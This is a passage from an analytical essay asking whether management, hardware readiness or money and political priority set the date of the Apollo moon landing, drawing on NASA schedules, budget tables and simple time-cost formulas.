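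The usual PERT calculation follows only the longest chain of tasks, so its dates tend to be too early when many chains meet. Suppose the test stand was also due in month 10, and the stage and the stand each had an even chance of being ready by then. The test firing needed both, so if their delays were unrelated, it had a one in four chance of starting on time. This weakness mattered for Apollo because three stages, a spacecraft and a launch pad all had to be ready for a Saturn V launch.

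### Making delays visible

In 1965 Rudolph's office told its staff to set a baseline for cost, schedule and performance, measure progress against it, and display the results in a Program Control Center at Marshall. The room's charts included a Saturn V PERT network and tables of who was responsible for what. Marshall used standard symbols so that managers could read the charts in any control center.

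One wall display listed critical problems and the action each required. In an example from Bilstein's study, the problem was whether certain materials could safely touch the fluids in the rocket. Marshall's laboratories had to find out whether anyone already had the data, and run tests where nobody did. People could still disagree about what the charts showed. Before the second stage got into serious trouble, its project manager claimed adequate progress while the Program Control Office saw danger signs.

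Managers also used trend charts to find dates that kept slipping. A typical chart plots the launch date forecast in each report against the date of the report. If the forecast holds, the line is flat. If the launch slips a month every month, the line rises at 45 degrees. Seamans's *The Tough Decisions* (2005), his own account of Apollo, includes a trend chart for a hypothetical mission with a major delay and another for the 12 Gemini launches.

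The slope gives a crude forecast. Suppose that launch is officially *R* months away and the date has been slipping by *s* months per month. The remaining time shrinks by only 1 − *s* each month, so the launch will really come in

*R* / (1 − *s*) months.

If a launch is 12 months away and slips by half a month every month, it will happen in 24 months. In February 1965, the first Saturn V launch was scheduled for 23 months later, but it happened after 33. It slipped by an average of about nine days a month, which would be easy to excuse in any single monthly report.

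People had to explain the charts at regular meetings. Marshall began quarterly reviews with its contractors in late 1964 and monthly Saturn V reviews in early 1965. Mueller's management council also met monthly. According to Rees, it usually asked where the money had gone, whether the planned work was done, what the main technical problems were and how motivated people were. Mueller also occasionally brought the contractors' chief executives together to see one another's work, and he thought Apollo would have failed without these meetings.

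### Reviews before flight

The baselines and schedules led up to a series of reviews. According to American Spacecraft's *Searching for Order*, Mueller and Phillips picked out the main checkpoints themselves:

- The preliminary design review examined the basic design while engineers were still working out the details.
- The critical design review checked the drawings and specifications before the contractor began manufacture.
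- The configuration inspection compared a finished item with its drawings.
- The certification of flight worthiness confirmed that a particular stage or module was complete and qualified to fly.
- The design certification review judged whether the design of the whole vehicle was safe.
- The flight readiness review, held before each launch, decided whether the hardware and facilities were ready.

The configuration inspection showed that the contractor had built a stage to the drawings and that NASA knew exactly how it differed from the one that had passed the qualification tests. Without the inspection, a successful ground test would be weak evidence about the stage on the launch pad. NASA said the inspection did not show that a stage would work. Before the last two reviews, the configuration staff had to report the vehicle's current state and any unresolved items.

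### Why the centers resisted

The centers had been resisting headquarters since before Mueller arrived. Webb and Holmes had hired General Electric to help with reliability, checkout equipment and the integration of the whole vehicle. NASA found no objection at the centers to the help with reliability or checkout, but the centers did not want a contractor telling government engineers how to put their vehicles together. According to American Spacecraft's *Apollo Integration*, the three centers agreed in 1962 that they needed no "overall integration guidance from either GE or Headquarters". Two years later, Leavitt compared the centers to independent dukedoms.

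Marshall also had a working system of its own. According to Lichtgarn's review of *The Secret of Apollo*, people two levels below von Braun sent him a page of notes each week, and their bosses could not edit the notes first. He wrote comments in the margins and circulated the whole set, so everyone could see the problems in other departments. An engineer who found a problem had to solve it, find someone who could, or report it, even if it was outside his area. Configuration management set much stricter limits on who could change what. It probably looked like a step backward to people used to the notes, though the notes could not easily cover thousands of contractor employees.

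Phillips expected engineers to resist because they had to commit to firm requirements and specifications, which is uncomfortable while a stage is still in development and the numbers are likely to change. According to Lichtgarn, even von Braun asked for "a little more flexibility".

Rudolph's staff also often resented the paperwork, since he made each office write a plan of what it would do and how. Bilstein reports that most of the skeptics came around, because writing the plans made them think through how their work affected other offices. But Bilstein wrote his study at the request of the Saturn V office, so it may underrepresent the skeptics' side. The documents became so numerous that the office needed several weeks to decide which ones took precedence, and it then put up a chart to explain the order.

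Rocco Petrone, who managed the Apollo program at the Cape, hoped that NASA's *Apollo Documentation Administration* (1964) would get rid of unnecessary documents by making every center catalog the ones it needed. A year later his own plan had 85 topics under three headings. *Moonport* describes engineers who had once built and repaired their own instruments and now monitored contractors. They used to drop in on the director, but now they needed an appointment and an agenda. They missed the old days, although they accepted that a moon rocket needed a larger organization.

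Contractors disliked the close supervision too. Marshall kept a resident manager at each major plant, with a small staff and the authority to make some decisions on the spot. It also intervened in how companies organized themselves. Douglas, which built the third stage, had split control of its Sacramento test site between its engineering and manufacturing divisions. Lee James, who managed the Saturn I and IB at Marshall, told a 1964 review that "we forced Douglas to reorganize Sacramento into a separate entity". Marshall also helped choose the new head. It supervised Douglas less closely as the company gained experience, and James said he trusted Douglas to build the later stages once the first one had left the plant.

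Rees called configuration control "extremely fruitful" for Apollo, given the program's enormous cost and the consequences of failure. He warned that the same level of control could be too expensive for a project with less money.

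## The view that management choices set the landing date

The case for management starts from the claim that the technology for a moon landing was already within reach in 1961, as George Low's working group concluded that February. In April, according to Logsdon, von Braun told Vice President Lyndon Johnson that an all-out crash program could achieve a landing in 1967 or 1968. Yet by September 1963 Disher and Tischler expected the first attempt in late 1971. NASA then changed how it tested, organized and scheduled the work, and landed in July 1969. On this view, the technology was within reach throughout and the old plan was too slow, so the changes to the plan must have set the date.

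### What its supporters say

Mueller said there was no way to get the program to where NASA wanted it without "some drastically different things, one of which was all-up testing", so he was not claiming that all-up testing was enough by itself.

Webb gave a more political explanation for the decision. He recalled that Congress pressed President Johnson hard to cut spending after Kennedy's death. One senator threatened to vote against Johnson's tax bill unless NASA's spending stayed under $5 billion. Webb said NASA therefore turned to all-up testing, which seemed to be the only way to land within the decade. He called it "a very bold move". His chronology isn't quite right, because Mueller sent his teletype three weeks before Kennedy died. But Mueller mentioned recent budget reviews in the teletype, so Webb is probably right that money was one of the reasons.

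Von Braun's support is more striking because his own staff had opposed all-up testing. He later said that the landing could not have come as early as 1969 without it. Logsdon takes the remark from *Apollo: The Race to the Moon* (1989), by Charles Murray and Catherine Bly Cox. They call Mueller "the undisputed boss of manned space flight" from the day he arrived. Brunet's *Book review* describes their book as a human story, based on interviews, about the contributions of managers and engineers. Arthur Slotkin's biography of Mueller, *Doing the Impossible* (2012), also puts his management at the center of the story, as a biography usually would.

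The historian Stephen Johnson gives more weight to the management system than to Mueller himself. In a passage that Lichtgarn quotes from *The Secret of Apollo*, he writes that in the two years after Mueller's arrival Apollo went from "a loosely organized research team to a tightly run development organization". He contrasts this with Europe's failed attempt to build a launcher in the same period. This is good evidence that NASA's organization changed, but a tightly run program could be more reliable without being faster.

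NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* calls management perhaps the greatest challenge of Apollo and reports that Webb often said the technical problems were daunting but within grasp.

### The route to the moon

Supporters can also point to choices NASA made before Mueller arrived. The most important was lunar orbit rendezvous, which spared NASA from building Nova. It needed only one launch per landing, while earth orbit rendezvous would have needed more. It also let engineers design one craft for landing on the moon and another for reentering the earth's atmosphere, which von Braun thought would greatly simplify the work. In June 1962 he said that it offered the "highest confidence factor of successful accomplishment within this decade".

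NASA was slow to reach this conclusion. Logsdon describes how Seamans set up one study group after another in 1961:

- The first looked only at direct flight.
- The second compared four kinds of rendezvous in June. It considered meeting in lunar orbit but strongly preferred earth orbit.
- The third reported in August and looked only at earth orbit.

In November 1961 John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, bypassed his managers and sent Seamans a nine-page letter arguing for lunar orbit rendezvous. He acknowledged that Seamans might think he was "dealing with a crank". NASA's first reaction was to discipline him for going outside the approved channels, although Low thought he was largely right. The Houston center accepted his proposal early in 1962, and von Braun did so in June.

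NASA then lost another four months to an argument with the White House. Wiesner worried that a mission launched on a single Saturn V would have no weight to spare if the crew needed more protection from radiation. NASA could only call its choice tentative when it announced it on 11 July, and made it final on 7 November.

The time spent choosing a route to the moon held up less work than it seems. NASA chose North American to build the command module in November 1961 and settled on the Saturn V's five first-stage engines soon afterwards, so neither had to wait for the route. By 24 October 1962 Webb was ready to announce the lunar module contractor, so the argument with Wiesner may have delayed Grumman by only a few weeks. But if NASA had taken lunar orbit rendezvous seriously in June 1961, Grumman could probably have started many months earlier, and the lunar module was the part that was late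 in 1968. The choice of route therefore supports the view that management decisions affected the landing date, but here managers lost time as well as saving it.

### Overlapping the work

NASA also saved time through concurrency, which means starting work on production, facilities or a later version before the current version is fully developed and tested. General Schriever had used it to speed up Air Force missile development. Lichtgarn reports that von Braun resisted it and that a string of rocket failures discredited it.

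The tradeoff is easy to write down. Suppose a contractor starts production *k* months before the design is finished. There is a probability *p* that a late design change will force *r* months of rework. On average the contractor saves

*k* − *pr*

months. With a six-month overlap and a one-in-three chance of nine months of rework, the average saving is 6 − 3 = 3 months. This brings the end date forward only if the work is on the critical path.

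Apollo had several overlaps of this kind:

- **The launch site.** NASA announced in September 1961 that it would buy 125 square miles on Merritt Island, before it had chosen either the rocket or the route. If it had waited until the Saturn V was ready, the finished rocket would have had nowhere to fly from.
- **Gemini.** This was a separate program that flew two-man spacecraft in earth orbit. Its ten crewed flights in 1965 and 1966 gave NASA practice in rendezvous and docking while contractors were still building the Apollo spacecraft. It also helped with the Saturn V. According to *Race with the Decade*, pogo vibration in Gemini's Titan II rocket had threatened to end that program in 1963, and engineers cured it with devices that steadied the flow of propellants. When the Saturn V had the same trouble in 1968, NASA already knew roughly what to try. It put helium in the oxygen lines to act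 as a shock absorber.
- **The command module.** North American began work before NASA chose lunar orbit rendezvous, so its first version, Block I, could not dock with a lunar module. NASA kept Block I for early tests in earth orbit while North American developed Block II for the moon. The Block I craft on the second Saturn V flight had many Block II improvements, including a new hatch, so NASA could try these before Block II was ready to fly.

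The overlaps also had drawbacks. On 27 January 1967 three astronauts died when fire broke out in a Block I command module during a test on the launch pad. The review board found deficiencies in the module's design, workmanship and quality control. NASA had been preparing to fly a crew in a version it never meant to send to the moon, and the first crewed flight slipped from February 1967 to October 1968. The same flaw could also affect several spacecraft. By mid-February 1968, less than a month after the first lunar module flew, Grumman had inspected six more for cracks in their aluminum parts. It checked more than 1,400 components but could not reach some that were buried deep in the structure.

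Concurrency is strong evidence that scheduling choices mattered, because doing this work in sequence would surely have taken longer. It is weaker evidence that the decisions after 1963 mattered, since Gemini, the launch site and the early start on the command module all predate Mueller's arrival.

### Sending Apollo 8 to the moon

*Race with the Decade* describes the chance of landing within the decade as "touch-and-go" by the middle of 1968. The first uncrewed lunar module had done well enough that NASA had already decided in March not to fly a second. Mission planners had labeled the remaining steps with letters. C was a crewed test of the command and service module in earth orbit, and D added the lunar module. E repeated the test farther from earth, F was a rehearsal in lunar orbit, and G was the landing.

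NASA wanted to fly D by the end of the year, but the lunar module for it reached Florida with so many problems that it might not fly until February or March 1969. Low, who now ran the Apollo spacecraft office in Houston, suggested sending the command and service module to the moon alone. On 9 August he put the idea to Robert Gilruth, the director of the Houston center, and that afternoon they were in Huntsville, where von Braun and Phillips also liked it. Five days later the group took it to Thomas Paine, NASA's deputy administrator, who congratulated them on "not being prisoners of previous plans".

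The new flight, called C-prime, replaced E. Low's group also set internal dates for the later missions:

| Mission | Planned in August 1968 | Actual launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C-prime: command and service module to the moon | 1968 | 21 December 1968 (Apollo 8) |
| D: both spacecraft in earth orbit | 1 March 1969 | 3 March 1969 (Apollo 9) |
| F: rehearsal in lunar orbit | 15 May 1969 | 18 May 1969 (Apollo 10) |
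| G: landing | July or August 1969 | 16 July 1969 (Apollo 11) |

The change let NASA use a Saturn V that would otherwise have waited for a lunar module, and gave the agency experience of flying to the moon and back before the module was ready.

The time saved was probably two to three months. The last four flights in the table launched between 59 and 76 days apart. If NASA had waited for the lunar module, flown the D mission on 3 March and then kept the E mission, the same spacing would have put the landing in September or October 1969, still before the deadline. Logsdon thinks a landing by the end of 1969 would have become a remote prospect. I think he overstates the danger, although one serious failure could easily have used up the remaining months.

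Webb, who was at a United Nations conference in Vienna with Mueller, was shocked when he first heard the plan. The two men agreed to allow only planning until Apollo 7, the C mission, had succeeded, which it did in October. Even then Mueller wrote to Gilruth of "grave risks to the program as a whole". He worried that a failure could make the flight look like a reckless stunt flown only for propaganda, and that enthusiasm within NASA had kept people from raising justified concerns. Paine, who was acting administrator by then, approved the mission on 11 November.

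Mueller had been cautious about Apollo 8, but he wanted Apollo 10 to attempt the landing in May 1969, arguing that fewer flights meant less risk. The crew and the mission managers in Houston wanted a rehearsal first, and they got one. The lunar module assigned to Apollo 10 was also too heavy to land.

### Problems with the argument

Much of the testimony comes from the people who made the decisions. Webb, von Braun, Low, Phillips and Mueller all wrote chapters of *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, NASA's retrospective. They knew the program well, but they were unlikely to conclude that their choices had made little difference. Von Braun's remark about 1969 deserves more weight than Mueller's because von Braun had to change his mind. But he had staked his center's reputation on the plan, and his memory of the episode was unreliable.

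Even if NASA would have missed the deadline without all-up testing, this shows only that all-up testing was necessary to meet it. Something else could still have determined how soon after 1963 the landing came. Logsdon calls all-up testing and lunar orbit rendezvous keys to Apollo's success, but his essay contains no estimate of how much time all-up testing saved.

Management also failed in ways that cost time. In late 1965, more than a year before the fire, Phillips reviewed North American and told the company's president that he could not find "a substantial basis for confidence in future performance" on either the command module or the Saturn V's second stage. Webb learned of the review only in February 1967, when a senator asked him about it at a hearing, and he came to believe that Mueller had deliberately filtered what he was told. Lichtgarn notes that the accident investigators found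 no flaw in the basic management structure. Managers working within it had found the problem, but their warnings did not reach Webb or get the problem fixed in time.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with this view is a memo Webb sent to von Braun on 17 December 1966, which Logsdon reprints. Von Braun had told a magazine that the landing might come in 1968 if everything went well. Webb replied that NASA would have "very great difficulty" landing within the decade, even in the last quarter of 1969. He had a reason to sound pessimistic, because he was trying to protect the budget for all fifteen Saturn Vs. But all-up testing had been the plan for three years by then, and Webb still expected trouble with the deadline. He said the second stage was setting the pace, and he doubted that the lunar module would be ready for its first complete test.

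## The view that hardware readiness set the landing date

Webb's doubts in December 1966 were about two pieces of hardware, the Saturn V's second stage (the S-II) and the lunar module. The hardware view extends this reasoning to the whole program, holding that NASA could not attempt a landing until the rocket, the command module and the lunar module had all flown with a crew, so the date depended on the slowest of them. Managers could prevent unnecessary delays to that item, but they could not finish it before engineers had learned to weld its tanks or steady its engines.

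### The head start

Several of the hardest parts were under way before Kennedy's speech. The Air Force had wanted a very large engine since the mid-1950s, and NASA hired Rocketdyne to develop the F-1 in January 1959. Planners were working on the S-IV, the Saturn I's hydrogen-burning upper stage, in about 1958–59, according to American Spacecraft's *From the S-IV to the S-IVB*. Douglas later enlarged it into the S-IVB. In *Operational Experiences on the Saturn V S-IVB Stage*, Bauer (1968) traces the S-IVB's technology further back to the Thor missile. MIT had already designed the guidance system for the Polaris missile and studied how to steer a small probe to Mars when NASA hired it for Apollo, less than three months after the speech.

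The landing took ten and a half years, rather than eight, if counted from the F-1 contract. The lunar module did not have that head start. It took five years and two months from contract to first flight, a year less than the S-II, but Grumman started it fourteen months after North American started the S-II. The lunar module was the last major item ready to carry a crew.

### Planned and actual dates

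Most of the planned dates below come from Mueller's 1963 schedule. Those for the first crewed flight and the lunar module come from schedules of about 1966.

| Item | Planned | Actual | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Saturn IB launch (AS-201) | January 1966 | 26 February 1966 | 1 month |
| Command module for AS-501 reaches the Cape | May 1966 | 24 December 1966 | 7 months |
| S-II for AS-501 reaches the Cape | June 1966 | 21 January 1967 | 7 months |
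| First lunar module reaches the Cape | November 1966 | 27 June 1967 | 7 months |
| First Saturn V launch (AS-501) | January 1967 | 9 November 1967 | 10 months |
| First crewed command module flight | February 1967 | 11 October 1968 | 20 months |
| First lunar module flight | About March 1967 | 22 January 1968 | 10 months |
| Second Saturn V launch (AS-502) | April 1967 | 4 April 1968 | 12 months |
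| Third Saturn V launch (AS-503) | July 1967 | 21 December 1968 | 17 months |

The Saturn IB had the same senior managers and the same all-up rule as the Saturn V, yet its first launch was only a month late. Its first stage was an upgraded version of one that had flown ten times without a failure, while the Saturn V's lower two stages were new. This suggests that the hardware caused much of the difference in delay.

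Mueller's schedule allowed seven months between the rocket's arrival at the Cape and the launch of AS-501. The S-II stage arrived seven months late, and AS-501 launched nine and a half months after the stage arrived. So about seven months of the ten-month delay had built up before the stage reached Florida, and work at the Cape added less than three.

Delivering the S-II on time would not have recovered all seven months. The command module for the same flight arrived only four weeks before the S-II, so NASA might have launched only about a month sooner. The gain could have been larger if North American, which built both, let the command module fall behind schedule because the S-II was already late.

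The gap between the first and third Saturn V launches also grew, from a planned six months to more than thirteen. Engineers needed time to repair the faults that appeared on AS-502.

### Why the S-II was late

American Spacecraft's *Building the Saturn V* calls the S-II the program's pacing item, meaning the one that held up the rest, although NASA awarded its contract before the first stage's. The S-II was still changing size during bidding in June 1961. NASA had just widened it from about 22 feet to about 27 and warned that it might grow again. It ended up 33 feet across. A Marshall official told the bidders that settling the design first would have delayed the contract by six weeks.

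North American saved more than ten feet of length and about four tons by using a single insulated wall between the hydrogen and oxygen tanks. It built the tanks from an aluminum alloy that was especially strong at very low temperatures but hard to weld. Some welds ran more than a hundred feet around the stage, and at some joints the edges had to line up to within about a hundredth of an inch. Heat from the welding bent the thin metal. In one early attempt to join two sections of tank, the welders had finished 80 percent of the seam when the rest ballooned out of shape. They prevented this by tacking the sections together at evenly spaced points, then welding with two machines on opposite sides of the tank.

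The insulation caused nearly as much trouble. North American glued panels to the outside of the hydrogen tank, but air trapped behind them could turn to liquid and loosen the glue. The company pumped helium through grooves in the panels to prevent this, but pieces kept falling off in tests. It eventually sprayed foam directly onto the metal, which was cheaper and lighter. The first flight stage still had panels, and NASA's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Flight Evaluation Report* (1968) shows that crews finished modifying its insulation only two days before the rocket went to the pad.

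North American also lost two test stages. One broke apart in a structural test at its California plant in September 1965. The other went to Mississippi for engine firings in the spring of 1966. American Spacecraft's *Moving toward Operations* describes three attempts in May that faulty instruments cut short, followed by a successful 350-second run on 20 May. Fire broke out in two places during the next long run on 25 May. Three days later a hydrogen tank exploded, injuring five people and damaging the stand.

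The explosion seems to have been avoidable. According to Inside the Apollo Project's *Explosion Description/Picture* (2008), the crew was checking the tanks for leaks, and the man overseeing the stand was not a certified test conductor. This is weak evidence about the cause because it comes from a personal blog post that relies on two pages of an archive and counts six injured.

In July Phillips postponed the first Saturn V launch by a month because of problems with the test stage, according to *Moonport*. The S-II built for that launch reached Mississippi on 13 August for its own test firing, and technicians then found cracks in it. NASA moved the stage's delivery to the Cape from July to October, then to mid-November, and then to 9 January. It arrived on 21 January.

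### Preparing AS-501 for launch

Marshall built a hollow, spool-shaped cylinder to take the place of the late S-II stage, and in the autumn of 1966 crews at the Cape stacked the rest of the rocket around it and began testing. They finished an overall test of the vehicle three days after the real stage arrived. Managers could use the wait to find faults elsewhere, even though they could not speed up the S-II.

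Several more problems followed, and they overlapped:

- Inspectors found 22 cracked braces in the S-II's hydrogen tank soon after it arrived.
- After the command module fire on 27 January, NASA took the AS-501 spacecraft off the rocket in mid-February to examine it. Within a month inspectors had recorded 1,407 wiring discrepancies, and the repairs continued into June.
- Engineers modified the launch site's liquid oxygen system in the spring, which put preparations there five weeks behind.
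- In late May NASA decided to unstack the rocket because inspectors had found hairline cracks in the welds of another S-II at the factory. Crews lifted out the AS-501 stage on 3 June, found similar flaws and finished inspecting it on 16 June.

These delays overlapped because crews worked on several problems at once. The spacecraft's wiring was ready in mid-June, at about the same time as the S-II, and North American put the spacecraft back on the rocket on 20 June. The weld flaws therefore probably added little delay, although they would have held up the launch without the fire. The five weeks lost at the launch site also stopped mattering as the rocket fell further behind, according to American Spacecraft's *Apollo 4*.

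AS-501 reached the pad on 26 August. According to The Space Review's *And then on launch day it worked* (2017), the countdown rehearsal began on 27 September and took seventeen days, though Rocco Petrone had expected it to take six. On 4 October a computer failed with 45 minutes left in the countdown, and crews had to drain 502,000 gallons of propellant from the first stage. Five days later Petrone gave his exhausted team two days off. He began to plan in "Saturn V minutes", each equal to about five ordinary minutes.

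The rehearsal took eleven days longer than planned, which is small next to a ten-month delay. Part of the overrun was also unique to that rehearsal, since rehearsals for later flights took four days. Unfinished hardware delayed the launch center more. NASA had expected to spend four to six weeks in the assembly building and one on the pad, but contractors kept delivering stages and modules that needed extensive changes. Even Apollo 9, 10 and 11 each took more than five months to prepare.

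### The lunar module

The first lunar module was already more than two months overdue when the fire broke out, so the fire can explain only part of its delay. Grumman had struggled with the module's weight from the start. The company removed about 2,400 pounds in 1965, but the weight gradually rose again. In the spring of 1968 NASA used incentive payments to get Grumman to take another 50 pounds off the upper half and 150 off the lower half.

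The ascent engine was more worrying. It had to lift two astronauts off the moon, and it had no backup. Bell, which built it, could not get the fuel to burn stably. The trouble was in the injector, the part that sprays fuel and oxidizer into the combustion chamber. NASA thought Bell could probably solve the problem, but paid Rocketdyne to develop a second injector in case Bell failed.

*Race with the Decade* reports that by May 1968 Rocketdyne's injector was more stable than Bell's but had faults that nobody fully understood. Low chose to put it in Bell's engine and had Rocketdyne assemble the two. The engine had passed 53 tests by mid-June, and Low expected to finish qualifying it by mid-August. That left at most a few months before the lunar module's first crewed flight, which NASA still hoped to make that year.

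Other faults also took time. A window blew out of one module during a test, and another window cracked in a long high-temperature test, so Corning made stronger windows. Inspectors found broken wires in the first module meant for a crew, apparently because workers had been careless when they reworked it after testing.

### What the fire cost

Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in the fire. Their cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly more than sea-level pressure, which let the flames spread quickly, and they could not open the inward-opening hatch in time. NASA and North American replaced the hatch with one that opened quickly, removed flammable materials where they could and reworked the wiring. The command module for the first crewed flight reached the Cape on 30 May 1968, and inspectors found fewer faults in it than in any earlier one.

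The first crewed flight was 20 months late, but the fire probably delayed the landing by much less. The redesigned command module flew with a crew in October 1968, while the lunar module was not ready to do so until the following March. By then the lunar module was on the critical path, so the fire delayed the landing mainly through the changes it required to that spacecraft. It is hard to say how long those changes took, because Grumman was fixing the engine and the other faults in the same months.

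The command module also had problems before the fire. In October 1966 Lee Atwood, the president of North American, told Mueller that the cabin's environmental control system was the most serious threat to the schedule for the first crewed flight. Fixing such problems would probably have taken some of the 20 months even without the fire.

### Which delays were avoidable

The hardware view is most convincing for work that nobody had done before. Welding the S-II's tanks, insulating them and getting the ascent engine to burn steadily all took repeated trials, and engineers could not have predicted how many. But managers also affected the engine's development, because if NASA had not paid for Rocketdyne's injector in 1967, it would have had no tested alternative in 1968.

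Other delays came from poor control. Grumman's leaders underestimated the job of building the lunar module's ground test equipment, and in early 1966 this was holding up work at several sites. A NASA review team spent ten days at the company in June, and Grumman then began to track the equipment daily. By mid-October it was back on schedule. Cracks in the module's aluminum parts also caused delays. Engineers had surveyed the parts for this danger in 1964, but Gilruth admitted they had not done this properly.

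The S-II's delay is harder to attribute to either hardware or management. Boeing's first stage was just as wide and needed similarly long welds. Boeing also scrapped parts, and in late 1964 its first test version was 19 weeks behind schedule, but the company recovered and began firing tests in 1965. Marshall engineers had worked alongside Boeing from the start and built the first two flight stages themselves. North American worked in California with less help, and Phillips criticized its management in 1965. This contrast suggests that management contributed to the S-II's delay, but the first stage also used an alloy that was easier to weld, and it burned kerosene, so its fuel tank didn't need the insulation that liquid hydrogen requires. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the delay came from North American and how much from the design.

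NASA had good reasons to use pure oxygen in space, because adding nitrogen would have meant rebuilding the cabin to hold more pressure and complicating its air supply. It kept pure oxygen for flight after the fire. On the pad, however, it switched to a mixture of 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen, which needed no structural changes to the spacecraft. NASA could have made this change before the fire, so the danger on the pad came largely from its own poor judgment.

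The spacecraft on AS-501 had 1,407 wiring discrepancies, even though it never caught fire. A safer gas mixture in the cabin on the pad might have saved the Apollo 1 crew, but North American would still have had to repair the wiring if someone had looked closely enough to find the faults.

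## The view that money and political priority set the landing date

NASA could hire Rocketdyne to build a second injector for the lunar module because it had enough money to buy one it might never use. People who think money set the landing date believe most of Apollo worked this way. NASA already had capable engineers in 1961, when President Kennedy promised a landing by the end of the decade and Congress paid for it.

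NASA's long-range plans show how much money and political priority mattered. The plan of January 1961, the last under President Eisenhower, put a landing after 1970, and its largest rocket was too small to attempt one. The plan of January 1962 put the landing between 1967 and 1970. The date moved earlier mainly because NASA now planned to spend far more, though engineers had also learned a good deal in between. Neither plan had a president's formal approval.

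### The budget

NASA's budget rose from $964 million in fiscal 1961 to $5.1 billion in fiscal 1964. The table gives budget authority, the money Congress let NASA commit, from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. The percentages come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* and measure what the government paid out, which lags behind budget authority. Fiscal years then ran from July to June.

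| Fiscal year | NASA budget authority | NASA's share of federal spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | $1,825 million | 1.2% |
| 1963 | $3,673 million | 2.3% |
| 1964 | $5,100 million | 3.5% |
| 1965 | $5,250 million | 4.3% |
| 1966 | $5,175 million | 4.4% |
| 1967 | $4,966 million | 3.4% |
| 1968 | $4,587 million | 2.7% |
| 1969 | $3,991 million | 2.3% |

The budget peaked four years before the landing and had fallen by 24 percent by fiscal 1969. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) attributes the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's shift from developing and buying hardware to flying it.

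The workforce grew about as fast. NASA's own staff went from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964 (Dreier 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). Far more people worked for contractors. In January 1963 NASA's programs employed about 42,000 scientists and engineers, including those in industry and universities, which was 3 percent of the country's total. NASA expected to need 97,000 two years later. The usual figure for the whole workforce at its peak, including factory workers, is about 400,000.

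Casey Dreier, who heads space policy at the Planetary Society, has also reconstructed Apollo's cost from NASA's old budget submissions. The society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives his total as $25.8 billion from 1960 to 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. This includes $6.6 billion for the Saturn V, $3.8 billion for the command and service module and $2.4 billion for the lunar module. Adding Gemini and the robotic moon probes brings the total to $28 billion, more than half of NASA's spending in those years. Dreier calculates in *Project Apollo 1960 - 1973* that a project taking the same share of the economy in 2020 would have cost $655 billion.

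These totals depend on poor records. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, describes notes from an undated meeting at which cost estimators tried to agree on a figure for Apollo and found the data "extremely sketchy". But nobody doubts that spending rose steeply and peaked early. Dreier argues that Apollo "had the money it needed when it needed it", so engineers could work on the hard problems first. He thinks most later NASA programs missed their original schedules because they lacked this advantage.

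### The political commitment

Kennedy cared more about competing with the Soviet Union than about reaching the moon. In April 1961, days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked for a program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". Logsdon, who has written several books on the decision to go to the moon, argues that it was political from the start. A landing was far enough in the future that the Soviet lead in large rockets might not decide the race. Logsdon also thinks the circumstances were so unusual that Apollo is a poor model for later projects.

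The public deadline helped Webb protect the budget. According to Seamans, Webb often told congressional committees that even a small cut would end the chance of landing within the decade. This can't have been true of every cut, because the budget fell for four years and NASA still landed on time. But a member of Congress who voted to cut NASA's budget risked taking the blame for a missed deadline. Seamans also says that Kennedy and Johnson squeezed other spending to pay for the landing.

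The political commitment to the landing was less firm than the speeches implied. In September 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the moon with the Soviet Union. His assassination two months later probably made the goal harder to abandon, because it had become part of his legacy.

### Holmes against Webb

The clearest test of how much Kennedy would pay for speed came in the autumn of 1962. Holmes wanted NASA to ask Congress for a supplemental appropriation, meaning extra money during the budget year, to cover the rising costs of Gemini and Apollo. Webb refused, with the support of Seamans and Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator. He also refused to take the money from NASA's other programs.

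Holmes believed the president had told him to win a race. Webb wanted the United States to lead in space science and technology overall, and he feared an all-out landing effort would leave too little for everything else. They took the argument to the White House in November 1962. When Kennedy asked whether the landing was NASA's top priority, Webb said it was not. Kennedy told him he was "not that interested in space" apart from beating the Soviets. Webb conceded that the landing was important but would not take responsibility for a program he thought was unbalanced. Kennedy accepted this, according to NASA's *Chariots for Apollo*.

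The quarrel resumed in early 1963, when Gemini's expected cost passed $1 billion, almost double the first estimate, and its schedule slipped. In March Holmes told Congress that the refusal to ask for extra money had delayed Gemini and Apollo by four or five months. Kennedy backed Webb again, and NASA soon announced that Holmes would return to industry.

Holmes's figure is believable. It matches the five-month saving from extra money given in Wiesner's memo of January 1963. But the two figures may well be the same estimate, since Holmes's office was the obvious source for both. Both also predate the serious trouble with the Saturn V's second stage, which extra money in 1963 might not have prevented.

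The episode also complicates the claim that political priority set the date. Kennedy was willing to pay for a landing within the decade, but he would not overrule Webb to get one five months sooner. A program with such a deadline has little reason to finish very early. This is consistent with a landing five months before the end of 1969, although planners in January 1963 had expected to attempt one in 1967 on the existing budget.

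### Why money was a reason for all-up testing

A shortage of money also helped bring about all-up testing, the management change that gets the most credit for the landing. NASA had originally asked Kennedy for $5.75 billion, more than it received in any year of the 1960s. Mueller and Webb both linked all-up testing to budget pressure. Flying the Saturn V one live stage at a time would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars more, and Grau, who doubted the new plan, thought Mueller wanted to avoid this cost.

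Money and management therefore affected the schedule together, and the months saved can't be divided between them. NASA changed how it tested the Saturn V partly because it could not afford to do otherwise. With the extra money Holmes wanted, it might have kept the old test plan for longer, and testing could have been slower as a result. But all-up testing worked only because NASA could pay for years of ground tests, factories and test stands.

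### How much time money can buy

Economists who studied weapons programs in the 1960s described the relation between time and money as a curve. *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (Peck and Scherer, 1962) drew on case histories of twelve weapons programs and seven commercial products. On this curve, a project's cost rises as its duration shrinks, and each further month saved costs more than the one before. The curve ends at a minimum duration that no amount of money can shorten.

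Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, showed why this happens even when extra workers are as productive as the first ones. Suppose that a team has *N* possible solutions to a technical problem. Each costs *M* to try, takes one period, and fails with probability *q*. If the team spreads the attempts evenly over *T* periods and stops when one succeeds, the expected cost is

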